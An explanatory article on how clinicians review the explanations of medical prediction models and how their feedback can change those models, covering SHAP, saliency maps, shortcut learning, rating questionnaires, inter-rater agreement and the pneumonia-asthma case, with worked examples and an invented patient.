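# How clinicians review a medical model's explanations, and how their feedback changes the model

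## What clinicians are shown and what their feedback can change

A clinical prediction model takes facts about a patient, such as age, blood results or tumour stage, and returns the probability of an outcome. An imaging model does the same with an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of the skin. Many of these models learn from past records and end up with hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, too many for anyone to read through. Developers therefore add explanations, which are any displays of why a model gave an output, such as a bar chart, a highlighted image or a paragraph of text.

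Some developers also ask clinicians whether the model's stated reasons make medical sense. A dermatologist can often see immediately that a feature should not influence a diagnosis. It is less obvious what developers should do about the objection, because the fault may lie in the data, the model, the explanation or the clinician's expectations, and each calls for a different response.

### One review from start to finish

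Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, built a model to predict whether a man treated for prostate cancer would be alive ten years later. The team, based mainly at Stanford, took 85,432 patients from a US cancer registry and trained an ensemble of decision trees on 23 features, among them age, tumour stage and type of treatment. They held back a fifth of the patients for testing. On those patients the model scored an AUC of 0.77. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.)

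When the team plotted the model's average prediction against one feature at a time, with every other feature fixed, they found a problem that was not apparent from the score. The curve for tumour stage should have fallen throughout, since a more advanced tumour does not improve the odds of survival, but it rose in some places and fell in others. The curves for PSA, a blood marker of prostate disease, and for the secondary Gleason pattern, a grade of how abnormal the cancer cells look, had the same fault. It occurred even at values that many patients shared.

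The team surveyed five clinicians to learn which curves should run in only one direction, asking how an increase in each feature would affect survival if nothing else changed. Where most of the five agreed, the engineers discussed the answer with their main clinical collaborator, and the group chose nine features for which an increase should only lower predicted survival. They then retrained the model with a constraint for each of the nine. The new curves fell as they should, and the AUC remained 0.77.

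The tidy curves prove little, because the constraints allowed nothing else. The unchanged AUC is more informative, because it shows that the strange bumps had not been making the model more accurate. Removing them did not improve performance either, except when the team trained on only 100 or 200 patients. The choice of constraints also mattered, since performance fell when the team imposed ones that contradicted clinical experience.

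These five clinicians had answered survey questions about prostate cancer in general, without judging explanations. In a later experiment, six clinicians compared explanations from the constrained and unconstrained models. Each clinician reviewed 36 patients and saw two bar charts per patient, one from each model, of SHAP values (scores for how much each feature contributed). The team picked half of the patients at random and half from the quarter on which the two models' SHAP values differed most. Every clinician first watched a ten-minute video and answered ten questions about the data and the charts, then recorded which chart showed the better prediction and how confident they were, from 1 to 5. The clinicians were more likely to pick the constrained model when the two models differed more on a patient. The team had used the survey answers to change the model, but it did not feed these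 216 judgments back into training.

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, had already described the full cycle as an algorithm. The program fits a model to the labelled cases, picks a new case, and shows a person the model's prediction with an explanation. The person corrects the label if it is wrong, or marks the parts of the explanation that should not have counted. The program turns those marks into new training examples and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

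Programs of this type usually pick cases where the model's output is uncertain. This uses an expert's time well when the expert supplies labels, but it may be a poor way to find shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid medical link to it. A model with a strong shortcut can give very confident outputs, and those cases would seldom reach the reviewer.

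### The kinds of explanation

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 31 studies in which people evaluated explanations from clinical decision-support systems. More than 80% of them used explanation methods that developers apply to a finished model, such as SHAP for tables of patient data and Grad-CAM for images.

SHAP produces attributions, which are numbers stating how much each input contributed to one output. It calculates them by averaging each input's effect over the orders in which inputs can be added. LIME, an older, related method, produces attributions by altering the case many times and fitting a simple linear formula to the model's outputs. Grad-CAM produces a saliency map, an image overlay marking the regions that most influenced the output. It computes the map from the gradients at a late layer of the network,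 which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes there.

Rules are short statements such as "if these conditions hold, then high risk". The Anchors method searches for conditions under which the model almost always gives the same output.

Concept methods explain a model's predictions in the vocabulary of the specialty. One such method, TCAV, can test whether a skin-cancer classifier relies on a pigment network (a mesh of brown lines in a mole). A developer gathers images that contain a pigment network and images picked at random, then finds the direction in the classifier's internal activity that separates the two sets. Finally, the developer measures how sensitive the prediction is to that direction. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe TCAV and compare it with their own method in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*.

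A counterfactual is an altered version of the case that would have received a different output. For tabular data, a program searches for a change in the inputs that moves the prediction. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) gives an example from a study with ten clinicians, "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". One of the ten liked such statements because "I can tell the patient what to change". That reading is risky because the statement describes how the model's output changes with one input. It doesn't establish that lowering this patient's cholesterol would cause the same drop in the patient's risk.

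For images, clinicians can compare versions of a picture redrawn by a generative model. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used this method to study five skin-lesion classifiers, producing a more benign and a more malignant version of the same lesion. Two dermatologists, working independently and blinded, recorded how the versions differed across thousands of images. They noted differences that a saliency map would probably have missed, such as darker pigment, more colours or a pinker tint over the whole photograph, because none of these is confined to one spot that an overlay could mark.

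Written rationales are the newest of these displays. In *NEURON* (2026), a language model writes a narrative from the SHAP values, the patient's data and retrieved clinical evidence.

### A SHAP value by hand

SHAP charts appear in many reviews, so an example of the arithmetic behind them is useful. Suppose a model predicts the risk of a complication from two features, A and B. With neither feature known, the predicted risk is 10%, the average for all patients. It is 20% with only A known, 14% with only B known, and 30% with both known. Together, the two features raise the predicted risk by 20 percentage points, which SHAP divides between them.

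Adding A first raises the risk from 10% to 20%, so A gets 10 points. Adding B then raises it to 30%, so B also gets 10. If B is added first, it raises the risk from 10% to only 14% and gets 4 points, and A then raises it to 30% and gets 16. SHAP averages the two orders, giving A 13 points and B 7, which sum to the 20-point rise. Equivalently, A alone adds 10 points and B alone adds 4, and SHAP evenly splits the other 6, which arise only when both are present.

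Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the general formula. For feature *i* in a set *F* of features,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where *f(S)* is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket is the change that feature *i* makes when it joins the group *S*, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which it joins at exactly that point. With two features, both fractions are one half.

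A model with 23 features, like the prostate model, has more than eight million subsets of features, so software often estimates the values in the charts or uses the model's structure to calculate them. Most models also cannot run with a feature missing, so the software has to fill the gap, typically with values from other patients. A common simplification treats the features as independent, but tumour stage and PSA are not, so some of the filled-in patients may be unlike any real one.

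If A were unknown, the prediction would drop from 30% to 14%, which is 16 points, so the 13 points also do not measure the effect of leaving A out. A clinician is unlikely to guess any of this from a bar chart. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a qualitative study with cardiovascular staff, one participant admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was, though most participants found the display intuitive after a brief explanation.

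### Plausibility and faithfulness

Another clinician in that study approved of a SHAP chart because it ranked NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, at the top, which "matches what I would have guessed". This is a judgment of plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what a clinician expects. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating the two because people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. They reason that anyone who already understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

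A melanoma classifier may rely on the pigment of a mole or on the ink a surgeon has drawn beside it, and a saliency map may highlight one or the other.

| | The model relies on pigment | The model relies on ink |
|---|---|---|
| The map highlights pigment | Plausible and faithful. The clinician approves, correctly. | Plausible but unfaithful. The clinician approves a faulty model. |
| The map highlights ink | Implausible and unfaithful. The clinician objects to something the model does not do. | Implausible but faithful. The clinician finds a real fault. |

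A clinician can judge whether an explanation is medically plausible, but nothing on the screen shows whether it describes how the model reached its prediction. The dangerous case is an explanation that is plausible but doesn't describe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that written rationales are prone to this, because a text generator trained on human explanations learns to produce sentences that people find convincing, with no guarantee that they describe the model. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a senior endocrinologist reviewed a small set of written explanations. Some closely matched the endocrinologist's own assessment, while others sounded plausible but put too much weight on weak or irrelevant signals. The review could not establish whether the model's predictions had depended on those signals.

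Faithfulness therefore needs a separate test, usually an intervention such as erasing the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test after their dermatologists reported that a pink tint swayed several classifiers. They digitally shifted the colour of 20,260 images and ran the classifiers again. One classifier predicted benign more often for pinker images and another predicted malignant more often, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. Colour was easy to change on its own, but in 2023 the team had no reliable way to add a pigment network to a mole without altering the rest of the image.

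Rahman and colleagues have since built an image generator with a separate control for each of seven such structures, but it only partly solves the problem. Turning up the control for pigmentation changed the reading for the blue-whitish veil more than twice as much as the reading for pigmentation. They also trained classifiers to detect one known structure each, so they knew the right explanation in advance. Their own method recovered the target in all 16 of the carefully matched classifiers, and TCAV did so in 11. An earlier version of this check had failed because the training images for one target also differed in other structures. The labels came from another model rather than from dermatologists, so this tests the explanation methods under favourable conditions, though most explanations are tested much less before a clinician sees them.

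In a narrative of the kind *NEURON* produces, the SHAP values may misrepresent the model, and the text may misrepresent the SHAP values. *NEURON* measures these two problems separately. It also measures clinical plausibility by comparing the claims in the text with guideline rules.

### Right and wrong reasons

Assume for the moment that the explanation is faithful. Teso and Kersting distinguish three cases that a reviewer can meet.

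- The output is right and so are the reasons. The reviewer has nothing to correct.
- The output is right but the reasons are wrong. The reviewer supplies an explanation correction, a statement that some feature or image region should or should not count.
- The output is wrong. The reviewer supplies the correct label, and the algorithm asks for nothing more.

In the third case, where the prediction is wrong, Teso and Kersting treat the explanation as wrong too. In medicine, though, a wrong prediction can rest on sound reasons. One classifier in the audit by DeGrave and colleagues called a benign mole malignant because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team found the mole worrying for the same reasons and would have taken a biopsy. A reviewer who marked those reasons as wrong would make the model worse.

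Reviewing a model's explanations is worthwhile because it can reveal correct outputs reached for the wrong reasons. Accuracy tests miss these cases because they check only whether the output is correct. If the test patients come from the same source as the training patients, a shortcut the model learned in training also works on them.

The clearest figures come from a study of plant disease. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell diseased sugar-beet leaves from healthy ones. It was 99% accurate in cross-validation, where each image takes a turn as test material, but saliency maps highlighted the agar gel under the leaves. When the team replaced the background with a uniform average, accuracy fell to 81% or to 50%, which is chance, depending on which average they used. After they retrained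 the network not to rely on the background, it scored 87% and 82% on the altered images. Its accuracy on the ordinary images was 95%, so a comparison on those images alone would have favored the faulty network.

Something similar happened with patients in a test cited by Rahman and colleagues, where surgical skin markings cut the specificity of a certified melanoma classifier (the share of benign lesions it correctly identifies as benign) from 84.1% to 45.8%. Even without a shortcut, AUC may give no grounds for choosing between models. The two prostate models had the same AUC but behaved quite differently.

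### Where the feedback can go

Responses to a clinician's objection can range from making a correction in a spreadsheet to abandoning the model.

| Destination | What the developer does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Data repair | Corrects labels or values, drops bad records, adds missing kinds of case | The records are wrong or one-sided |
| Feature removal | Deletes an input and retrains | The feature should never count |
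| Direct editing | Changes part of the learned model by hand, for example one risk curve | The model is simple enough to edit in pieces |
| Reweighting | Gives some training examples more influence than others | Too few examples contradict the shortcut |
| Explanation loss | Adds a term to the training objective that penalizes explanations which contradict the corrections | Reviewers can mark what should not count |
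| Decision not to deploy | Keeps the model out of use | No available repair is good enough |
| No change | Leaves the model alone | The reasons hold up, or the objection does not |

The choice of correction depends as much on the type of model as on the clinician's objection. A developer can delete a column from a table of patient data, although other columns may carry the same information. If an image model relies on ink in the pictures, there is no column to delete. The developer might instead crop the pictures, collect new ones, or use Teso and Kersting's method, which adds copies of an image with the same label but with the offending region scrambled, so that the region no longer predicts the label. Schramowski and colleagues tested this method on pictures of clothing with planted decoy pixels. Their network had scored 97% in training but 48% in testing, and adding one scrambled copy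 of each training image raised its test score to 82%. The reviewer was a program that marked every decoy correctly, which clinicians can't be expected to do.

Wrong records are also easier to repair than accurate but misleading ones. The well-known pneumonia model linked asthma to a lower risk of death because that pattern was really in the data, so correcting typing errors would not have removed it. The nine constraints on the prostate model are most like the explanation loss in the table, since both act during training, but a constraint forbids a behaviour while a loss only penalises it.

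Once a model is in use, a clinician can also act on a single prediction. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) separates feedback that leads to retraining, such as corrected labels, from "moderation", in which the clinician adjusts the output, an input or a selected parameter without retraining the model. Its systematic search started from 3,466 records and found 15 studies that met its criteria for this stage.

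Leaving a model unchanged after clinicians review it can be the right decision, though sometimes it is a failure, as when nobody has planned what to do with their answers. Several of the classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues audited responded to brown spots on the skin around a mole. No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma mentions such spots, so a dermatologist might well reject them as a basis for diagnosis. But they may reflect years of sun exposure, which does raise the risk of melanoma. Deciding whether the spots are a shortcut or a legitimate clue requires evidence about patients that two dermatologists cannot get from looking at pictures.

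## Review templates and what clinicians' ratings show

The dermatologists who noticed brown spots around the moles were on the research team and could describe whatever they saw. Most clinicians who review explanations instead answer a fixed set of questions, so developers learn only about what they thought to ask. If developers ask whether an explanation is clear, a clinician who finds it clear but medically wrong will rate it highly.

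### Questionnaires, scales and interviews

Most questionnaires consist of Likert items, which are statements that a person rates from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", usually on a scale of 1 to 5. A typical statement is that an explanation is clear, plausible or useful. Each item takes seconds to answer, which helps when the reviewers are busy doctors.

The System Causability Scale, which Andreas Holzinger and colleagues published in 2020, has ten items that people rate from 1 to 5. They rate, for example, whether they understood the explanations without help and whether they received them in time. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. One item, on whether the data included all the relevant known causal factors, comes close to medical content. But a reviewer who gives that item the lowest rating and the other nine the highest still gives a total score of 0.92 out of 1.

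The explanation satisfaction scale covers similar topics. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* adapted it into seven open questions and put them to 15 German cardiovascular professionals. The questions covered comprehension, level of detail, completeness, actionability, usefulness, accuracy and trust. The accuracy question asked what clinicians could learn from the explanation about the prediction's reliability, not whether the explanation was medically correct.

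These were semi-structured interviews, in which everyone gets the same main questions and the interviewer follows up on the answers. Open answers can contain objections that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. One cardiologist, shown a counterfactual in which a higher haemoglobin level lowered the risk, warned that it "might prompt someone to give a transfusion", which would be the wrong treatment. Think-aloud studies, in which clinicians talk through their reasoning as they work on a case, can also pick up such objections.

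None of these instruments is a form for judging whether a model's reasons are medically correct. In one version of their survey, which covers 17 studies of clinical systems (the version described earlier covers 31), Gambetti and colleagues criticise the lack of a structured protocol for such evaluations. They cite a 2025 proposal by Brankovic and colleagues for 14 evaluation metrics, grouped into clinical, decision and model attributes, but this is only a list of things to measure. A validated form for medical correctness may exist, but researchers in the rating studies described here wrote or adapted their own questions. To validate a form, researchers would have to show that different clinicians fill it in similarly and that models with known faults get worse marks.

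### Three panels and their scores

In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) asked five clinicians from one institution to rate SHAP charts from a model that classifies whether a patient's diabetes is in remission after weight-loss surgery. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve cardiologists about a model that detects abnormal heartbeats. Their system uses a language model to turn the SHAP values for a beat into a short written report.

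| Panel | Statement, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, five clinicians | The features fit established clinical knowledge | Mean 4.60 out of 5 |
| | The ranking reflects clinical importance | 4.20 |
| | The summary chart is easy to understand without technical training | 3.60 |
| | The patient chart shows each contribution clearly | 3.80 |
| | I would trust outputs that come with SHAP explanations | 4.00 |
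| | The explanations identify risk factors that treatment can change | 4.40 |
| | I would use the tool as an additional aid | 4.00 |
| Heartbeats, twelve cardiologists | The explanation of the normal beat is plausible | 11 of 12 agree |
| | The explanation of the abnormal beat is clear | 10 |
| | The report increases trust | 11 |
| | The report provides new clinical insights | 7 |
| | I would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid | 9 |

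The 4.60 for agreement with clinical knowledge looks reassuring, but the choice of features almost guaranteed a high mark. The diabetes team counted a patient as in remission if HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was below 6.5% at least three months after the patient had stopped taking diabetes drugs. The team also gave the model the patient's current HbA1c as an input, along with seven other features measured at the same time as the outcome. Clinicians who agreed that HbA1c matters for remission were right, but the model had received part of the answer. When the team removed the inputs closest to the outcome, the AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.760. (The test set had only 23 patients, so these figures are rough.)

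Algeffari and colleagues disclose this leakage and say the full model describes a patient's current status and cannot forecast remission. The clinicians' ratings did not reveal the leakage, and none of the seven statements covered whether the information would be available before the outcome.

General statements can also miss a fault in a single chart. In the team's published example, an HbA1c of 5.5% counts against remission, and the accompanying text describes it as persisting high blood sugar, even though it is well below the study's own threshold of 6.5%. A clinician would probably have questioned this if they had to write down the expected direction for each feature. If asked whether the features fit established knowledge, they could simply note that HbA1c belongs on the list.

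With only five raters, one clinician can change the average considerably. The published mean, standard deviation and median for the summary chart fit only one set of whole-number ratings, four 4s and a 2. If the clinician who gave the 2 had given a 4, the mean would have been 4.00 instead of 3.60. The comments are more useful than the average here. Two clinicians said the summary chart needed explaining, and an endocrinologist warned that colleagues without data science training might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect.

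The cardiologists' answers have a different weakness. Khalid and colleagues asked whether the explanation of the normal beat was plausible, but for the abnormal beat, where a mistake could matter more, they asked only whether the explanation was clear. Every cardiologist saw the same reports, which the team made from "representative" beats, and both published examples explain correct predictions. On the model's main test, about 7% of the beats it flagged were false alarms, and it missed about 7% of the abnormal beats. A report on one of those errors would have been a harder test of whether the explanations help a cardiologist notice when the model is wrong.

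The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 61.5% to 99.8% for the share of cardiologists who say the report increases their trust. For the share who are comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid, the interval is 42.8% to 94.5%. These wide intervals cover only the uncertainty from asking twelve cardiologists instead of a larger group, not the uncertainty from showing them a few selected heartbeats. Maximising trust is also an odd goal, since a cardiologist should trust the model less when it is wrong.

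In the German interviews, the professionals compared three explanations of one prediction for one patient. Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first. The counterfactuals came second on average, and the Anchors rule came last. Ten participants complained that the rule, which used only two laboratory values, was too simple or added little. One said, "I already knew that", which shows that an explanation can agree entirely with medical knowledge without being useful to a specialist.

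Six of the 15 participants at first misread the counterfactuals, taking three separate scenarios for measurements over time. Twelve commented positively on how the same display helped them judge when to trust the model, so at least three people did both. The interviewer may have corrected the misreading before they spoke about trust, which couldn't have happened in an online questionnaire with no interviewer.

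Two senior cardiologists had also checked the patient case and the explanations for plausibility before the interviews. This check makes sense in a study of which format clinicians prefer, but it removes the implausible explanations that a review session is supposed to catch. The study provides little information about the model, which the researchers had trained on 173 observations and considered unfit for clinical use.

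### What high marks can establish

Ratings are good evidence of whether clinicians can read a display and would accept it. They can also expose obvious conflicts with medical knowledge. For example, participants in the interviews objected that a doctor cannot directly change NT-proBNP or raise a patient's haemoglobin at will.

Clinicians' ratings are poor evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. Gambetti and colleagues describe two examples in their survey. In a 2020 sepsis study by Kumar and colleagues, 78% of the physicians' answers expressed satisfaction with the LIME explanations, but the researchers found that LIME's explanations were inconsistent. Hwang and colleagues (2022) found that explanations convinced sleep technicians but did not help reveal which predictions were ambiguous. Experiments that deliberately show clinicians wrong explanations test this problem more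 directly.

Ratings are also weak evidence of patient benefit, since a clinician may like an explanation and act exactly as before. In one study cited in the survey (Kyrimi et al., 2020), clinicians trusted a model's predictions about blood clotting, but adding an explanation did not change their trust. In another (Matthiesen et al., 2021), clinicians said in interviews that it was useful to see the leading features behind a heart-rhythm prediction, but the explanations did not change what they did.

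Brennan and colleagues (2019) came closer to measuring a benefit. They compared physicians' estimates of surgical risk before and after they saw a system's output with its three leading features, and found net improvements of 12% and 16% in how the physicians classified risk for two complications. The improvements may have come from the prediction rather than the explanation, because the physicians saw both.

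Small panels are normal in this field. The cardiac pipeline study described earlier had ten clinicians, and the 17 studies in the survey had a median of 16 participants, with a range from 3 to 95. Many developers ask no clinicians at all. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* cites a review of 213 cardiac studies. Almost half of those studies did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% relied on feedback from healthcare professionals.

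### A template, filled in for an invented patient

A more useful form would ask for specific medical judgments, and most parts of such a form already appear in separate studies. Kumar and colleagues asked ten physicians to name the three features they thought the model had used, and only then showed them LIME's list. This order matters because seeing a familiar name at the top of a chart can feel like confirmation. The cardiologist who claimed to have expected NT-proBNP at the top had already seen the chart, so nobody can check that claim.

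The template below borrows the expected direction of each feature and the 1-to-5 confidence rating from the prostate-cancer study, and adds the role of each feature:

- A cause is something that would change the patient's risk if it changed.
- A proxy goes along with a cause without being one.
- An artefact comes from the way people collect or record data.
- If the clinician can't tell, the role is "unknown".

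The template also asks whether the judgment is based on a guideline, established knowledge or personal opinion, which gives someone a chance to check it. One cardiologist in the interviews, for example, rejected a counterfactual because a sodium level of 155 would be "incompatible with life". That level is dangerously high, but patients do survive it. The cardiologist may still have been right to reject the counterfactual, since nobody would raise a patient's sodium that far as a treatment, but a developer who turned the remark into a hard limit would introduce an error.

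**The patient, the model and all the values in this example are invented.** Mr A is 71 and lives at home with heart failure. A model estimates the probability that his condition will worsen sharply within a week.

*Clinician's judgment before seeing the model:* His risk is high, about 60%. He has gained 3 kg in four days, he is more breathless, and his NT-proBNP has risen. I would see him today.

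*Model's output:* 78%.

| Feature | Model's direction | Expected direction | Role | Known before the outcome? | Basis and confidence | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT-proBNP 5,200 pg/mL | Raises risk | Raises risk | Proxy for strain on the heart | Yes | Guideline, 5 | Keep |
| Haemoglobin 9.8 g/dL | Raises risk | Raises risk | Possible cause | Yes | Established knowledge, 4 | Keep |
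| Sodium 129 mmol/L | Lowers risk | Raises risk | Proxy for severe disease | Yes | Established knowledge, 4 | Check the records and plot the model's response to sodium |
| Furosemide dose doubled today | Raises risk | Raises risk | Artefact: his doctor already thought he was getting worse | No | Established knowledge, 5 | Remove the feature and retrain |
| Blood test on a Sunday | Raises risk | No effect | Unknown | Yes | Opinion, 2 | Compare Sunday patients with the others |

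*Overall comment:* The output is close to my estimate, but I doubt three of the five reasons. His weight gain, which worried me most, is not one of the model's inputs.

On a questionnaire, this clinician might well have agreed that the explanation was plausible, because the prediction is reasonable and the most important marker is at the top. The separate rows give developers something to investigate. Furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, is a realistic example of an input that can give away the answer. The heart-failure prototype did not use it as an input, but treatment with furosemide was used to confirm that a patient's condition had worsened, so including it would have given the model the answer.

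The sodium row lists a check rather than a repair because a surprising direction may come from a bad record or from the way SHAP handles related features. Engineers need to confirm that the model really responds to sodium this way before they change it.

No validation study has tested this combination of fields. A team that wants to use it could start by having two clinicians independently fill in the fields for the same patients.

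### Measuring agreement

Reviewers who approve nearly every explanation will often agree by chance, so counting matching answers is not enough to compare the two clinicians' forms. Suppose two clinicians judge the same 20 explanations as plausible or implausible, and each approves 16. If they both approve the same 14 and both reject the same 2, they agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%.

If each clinician approved 80% of the explanations at random, both would approve 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the pair covered:

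$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.80-0.68}{1-0.68}=0.375$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Now suppose that each clinician approves only 10 of the 20 explanations, with 8 approved by both and 8 rejected by both. They still agree on 80%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa rises to 0.60. A low kappa can therefore mean either that reviewers disagree or that nearly all the explanations they saw were good. A team should also report the raw agreement and include enough doubtful explanations for reviewers to disagree about.

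Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle missing answers and ordered scales such as Likert items. The labels for these values vary, so a value around 0.25 is "minimal" agreement on one common scale and "fair" on another.

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports a high Krippendorff's alpha of 0.815, but this measures how consistently two researchers sorted the interview transcripts into categories, not how much the 15 professionals agreed with each other.

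### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Clinicians disagree even on questions central to their daily work. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, studied what happens when developers train models on judgments that differ between clinicians. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital had each labelled the same 60 patient records on a five-point scale, from A for a relatively stable patient to E for severe cardiovascular instability. Each record contained six values that these doctors use regularly: adrenaline dose, noradrenaline dose, inspired oxygen, blood oxygen saturation, blood pressure and heart rate.

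Fleiss' kappa on the Glasgow data was 0.383, close to that of the first invented pair above. The paper cites similar figures from other specialties, including 0.34 for pathologists diagnosing certain breast lesions and 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression.

The researchers then trained an ensemble of decision trees on each consultant's labels. The eleven resulting models weighted the six values differently. The team ran them on 2,600 records from another intensive-care dataset, half from patients who went home or to another ward within the next hour and half from patients who died in the unit within that hour. Average agreement between pairs of models was low (Cohen's kappa 0.255), and for one pair it was slightly worse than chance. The models agreed less about the discharged patients (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about those who died (0.267). One consultant's model was the least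 likely to classify patients as ready for discharge, and two others were the most likely.

Some of this variation probably has nothing to do with the consultants. Sixty records are very few for training a model with five possible outputs, and few of the labels were E. Two models trained on slightly different samples from the same doctor might also have disagreed. The test was also strict, because the researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it was A for a patient about to leave or E for a patient about to die, and the consultants had not used the scale to predict either event.

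The consultants labelled patients and did not see any explanations, so the study is only indirect evidence about review sessions. But doctors who disagree on how ill a patient is are unlikely to agree much better on whether a model has sound reasons for its answer. If developers act on one clinician's review, they may end up with a different model than if they had acted on a colleague's.

### Combining several clinicians' judgments

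A majority vote is the simplest way to combine reviews, and the prostate-cancer team used one as the starting point for its constraints. It can work well when most reviewers know the answer and a few make careless mistakes. In the Glasgow study, however, majority voting consistently produced worse models than the best available, possibly because each consultant followed a fairly coherent rule and voting record by record mixed those rules into a pattern that was harder to learn from 60 examples.

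Sylolypavan and colleagues concluded that there may not always be a "super expert" whose labels should override everyone else's. They checked whether a model could learn each consultant's labels, and the models scored between 0.50 and 0.77, where 1 would mean reproducing every label. In most cases, they got the best models by forming a consensus only from the sets of labels that passed this check.

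This is a sensible filter for careless labels, but it can let through a doctor who is consistently wrong. It may also exclude a good doctor whose reasoning is too subtle for a model to learn from 60 examples. For explanation reviews, the equivalent check would show each clinician a few cases twice to see whether their answers stay the same, but it could also let through clinicians who are consistently wrong.

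A consensus meeting lets reviewers explain why they disagree. The paper on the Glasgow consultants lists four sources of inconsistent labels: too little information, too little expertise, simple error, and real differences in judgment. Discussion can quickly fix an error or an ambiguous instruction. For example, the two researchers who coded the German interviews worked separately on eight transcripts, discussed their differences and agreed on rules for the other seven. Discussion may not settle a real difference in medical judgment, and a junior doctor may give in to a senior one. Each reviewer should therefore complete the form alone before the meeting, and the team should keep the original answers.

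Developers can also keep the disagreement as data. Suppose five clinicians review Mr A's explanation, and three want to remove the Sunday blood test while two think it might be a useful proxy. A majority vote would remove it. Recording the split as 60% for removal lets developers treat the test differently from furosemide, which all five would remove. Perhaps they would penalise the model less for using the test. The percentage is crude, since one changed vote moves it by 20 points, and the training method has to accept partial judgments.

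The developers can also use the split to decide where to look for more evidence. They could check whether patients tested on Sundays were sicker on arrival, perhaps because only urgent cases get a blood test at the weekend. If so, the two clinicians in the minority had a point, though the feature could still fail at a hospital that runs routine tests every day.

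## Cases in which clinicians found a fault in a model or its data

No chart of the model can show whether Mr A's Sunday blood test is a shortcut, because that depends on how his hospital orders tests. The best-known fault in a clinical prediction model also came from how hospitals worked.

### A pattern that treatment produced

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, and one rule linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying, the opposite of what a doctor would expect.

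Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trace the rule to treatment. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the care was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In a talk, Caruana (2017) says another cause is that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner.

The records correctly showed that patients with asthma survived more often under the usual care. But the predictions were meant to help decide who got that care, and a hospital that followed the rule might have sent home the patients who had been surviving because they were admitted.

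The researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler method, over the neural networks, although its AUC on one of their two datasets was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the networks. They could have dealt with the asthma problem by deleting the feature or by training without those patients, but they worried that a network might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have advised against admitting them.

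Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a generalized additive model. Such a model draws a separate risk curve for each feature and adds up the readings:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here *p* is the probability of death, *β*₀ is a baseline, and each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one feature. The last sum covers a few pairs of features (ten in this model), which the software displays as heat maps. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so the terms can add up to any number and *p* will still be between 0 and 1.

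These curves are the model itself, so a doctor who looks at the asthma term sees exactly what the model does with asthma. A SHAP chart only summarizes a model, and the summary may be unfaithful. The team didn't lose accuracy by using the additive model, whose AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a large ensemble of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but this time anyone could repair the model by setting the term to zero or redrawing its curve. For an invented patient whose baseline and other terms add up to −1.5, an asthma term of −0.5 brings the total to −2.0, which corresponds to a 12% risk of death. Setting the asthma term to zero raises the total to −1.5 and the risk to 18%. If a doctor redraws the curve so that the term adds 0.5, the total rises to −1.0 and the risk to 27%. Neither edit changes the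 other curves.

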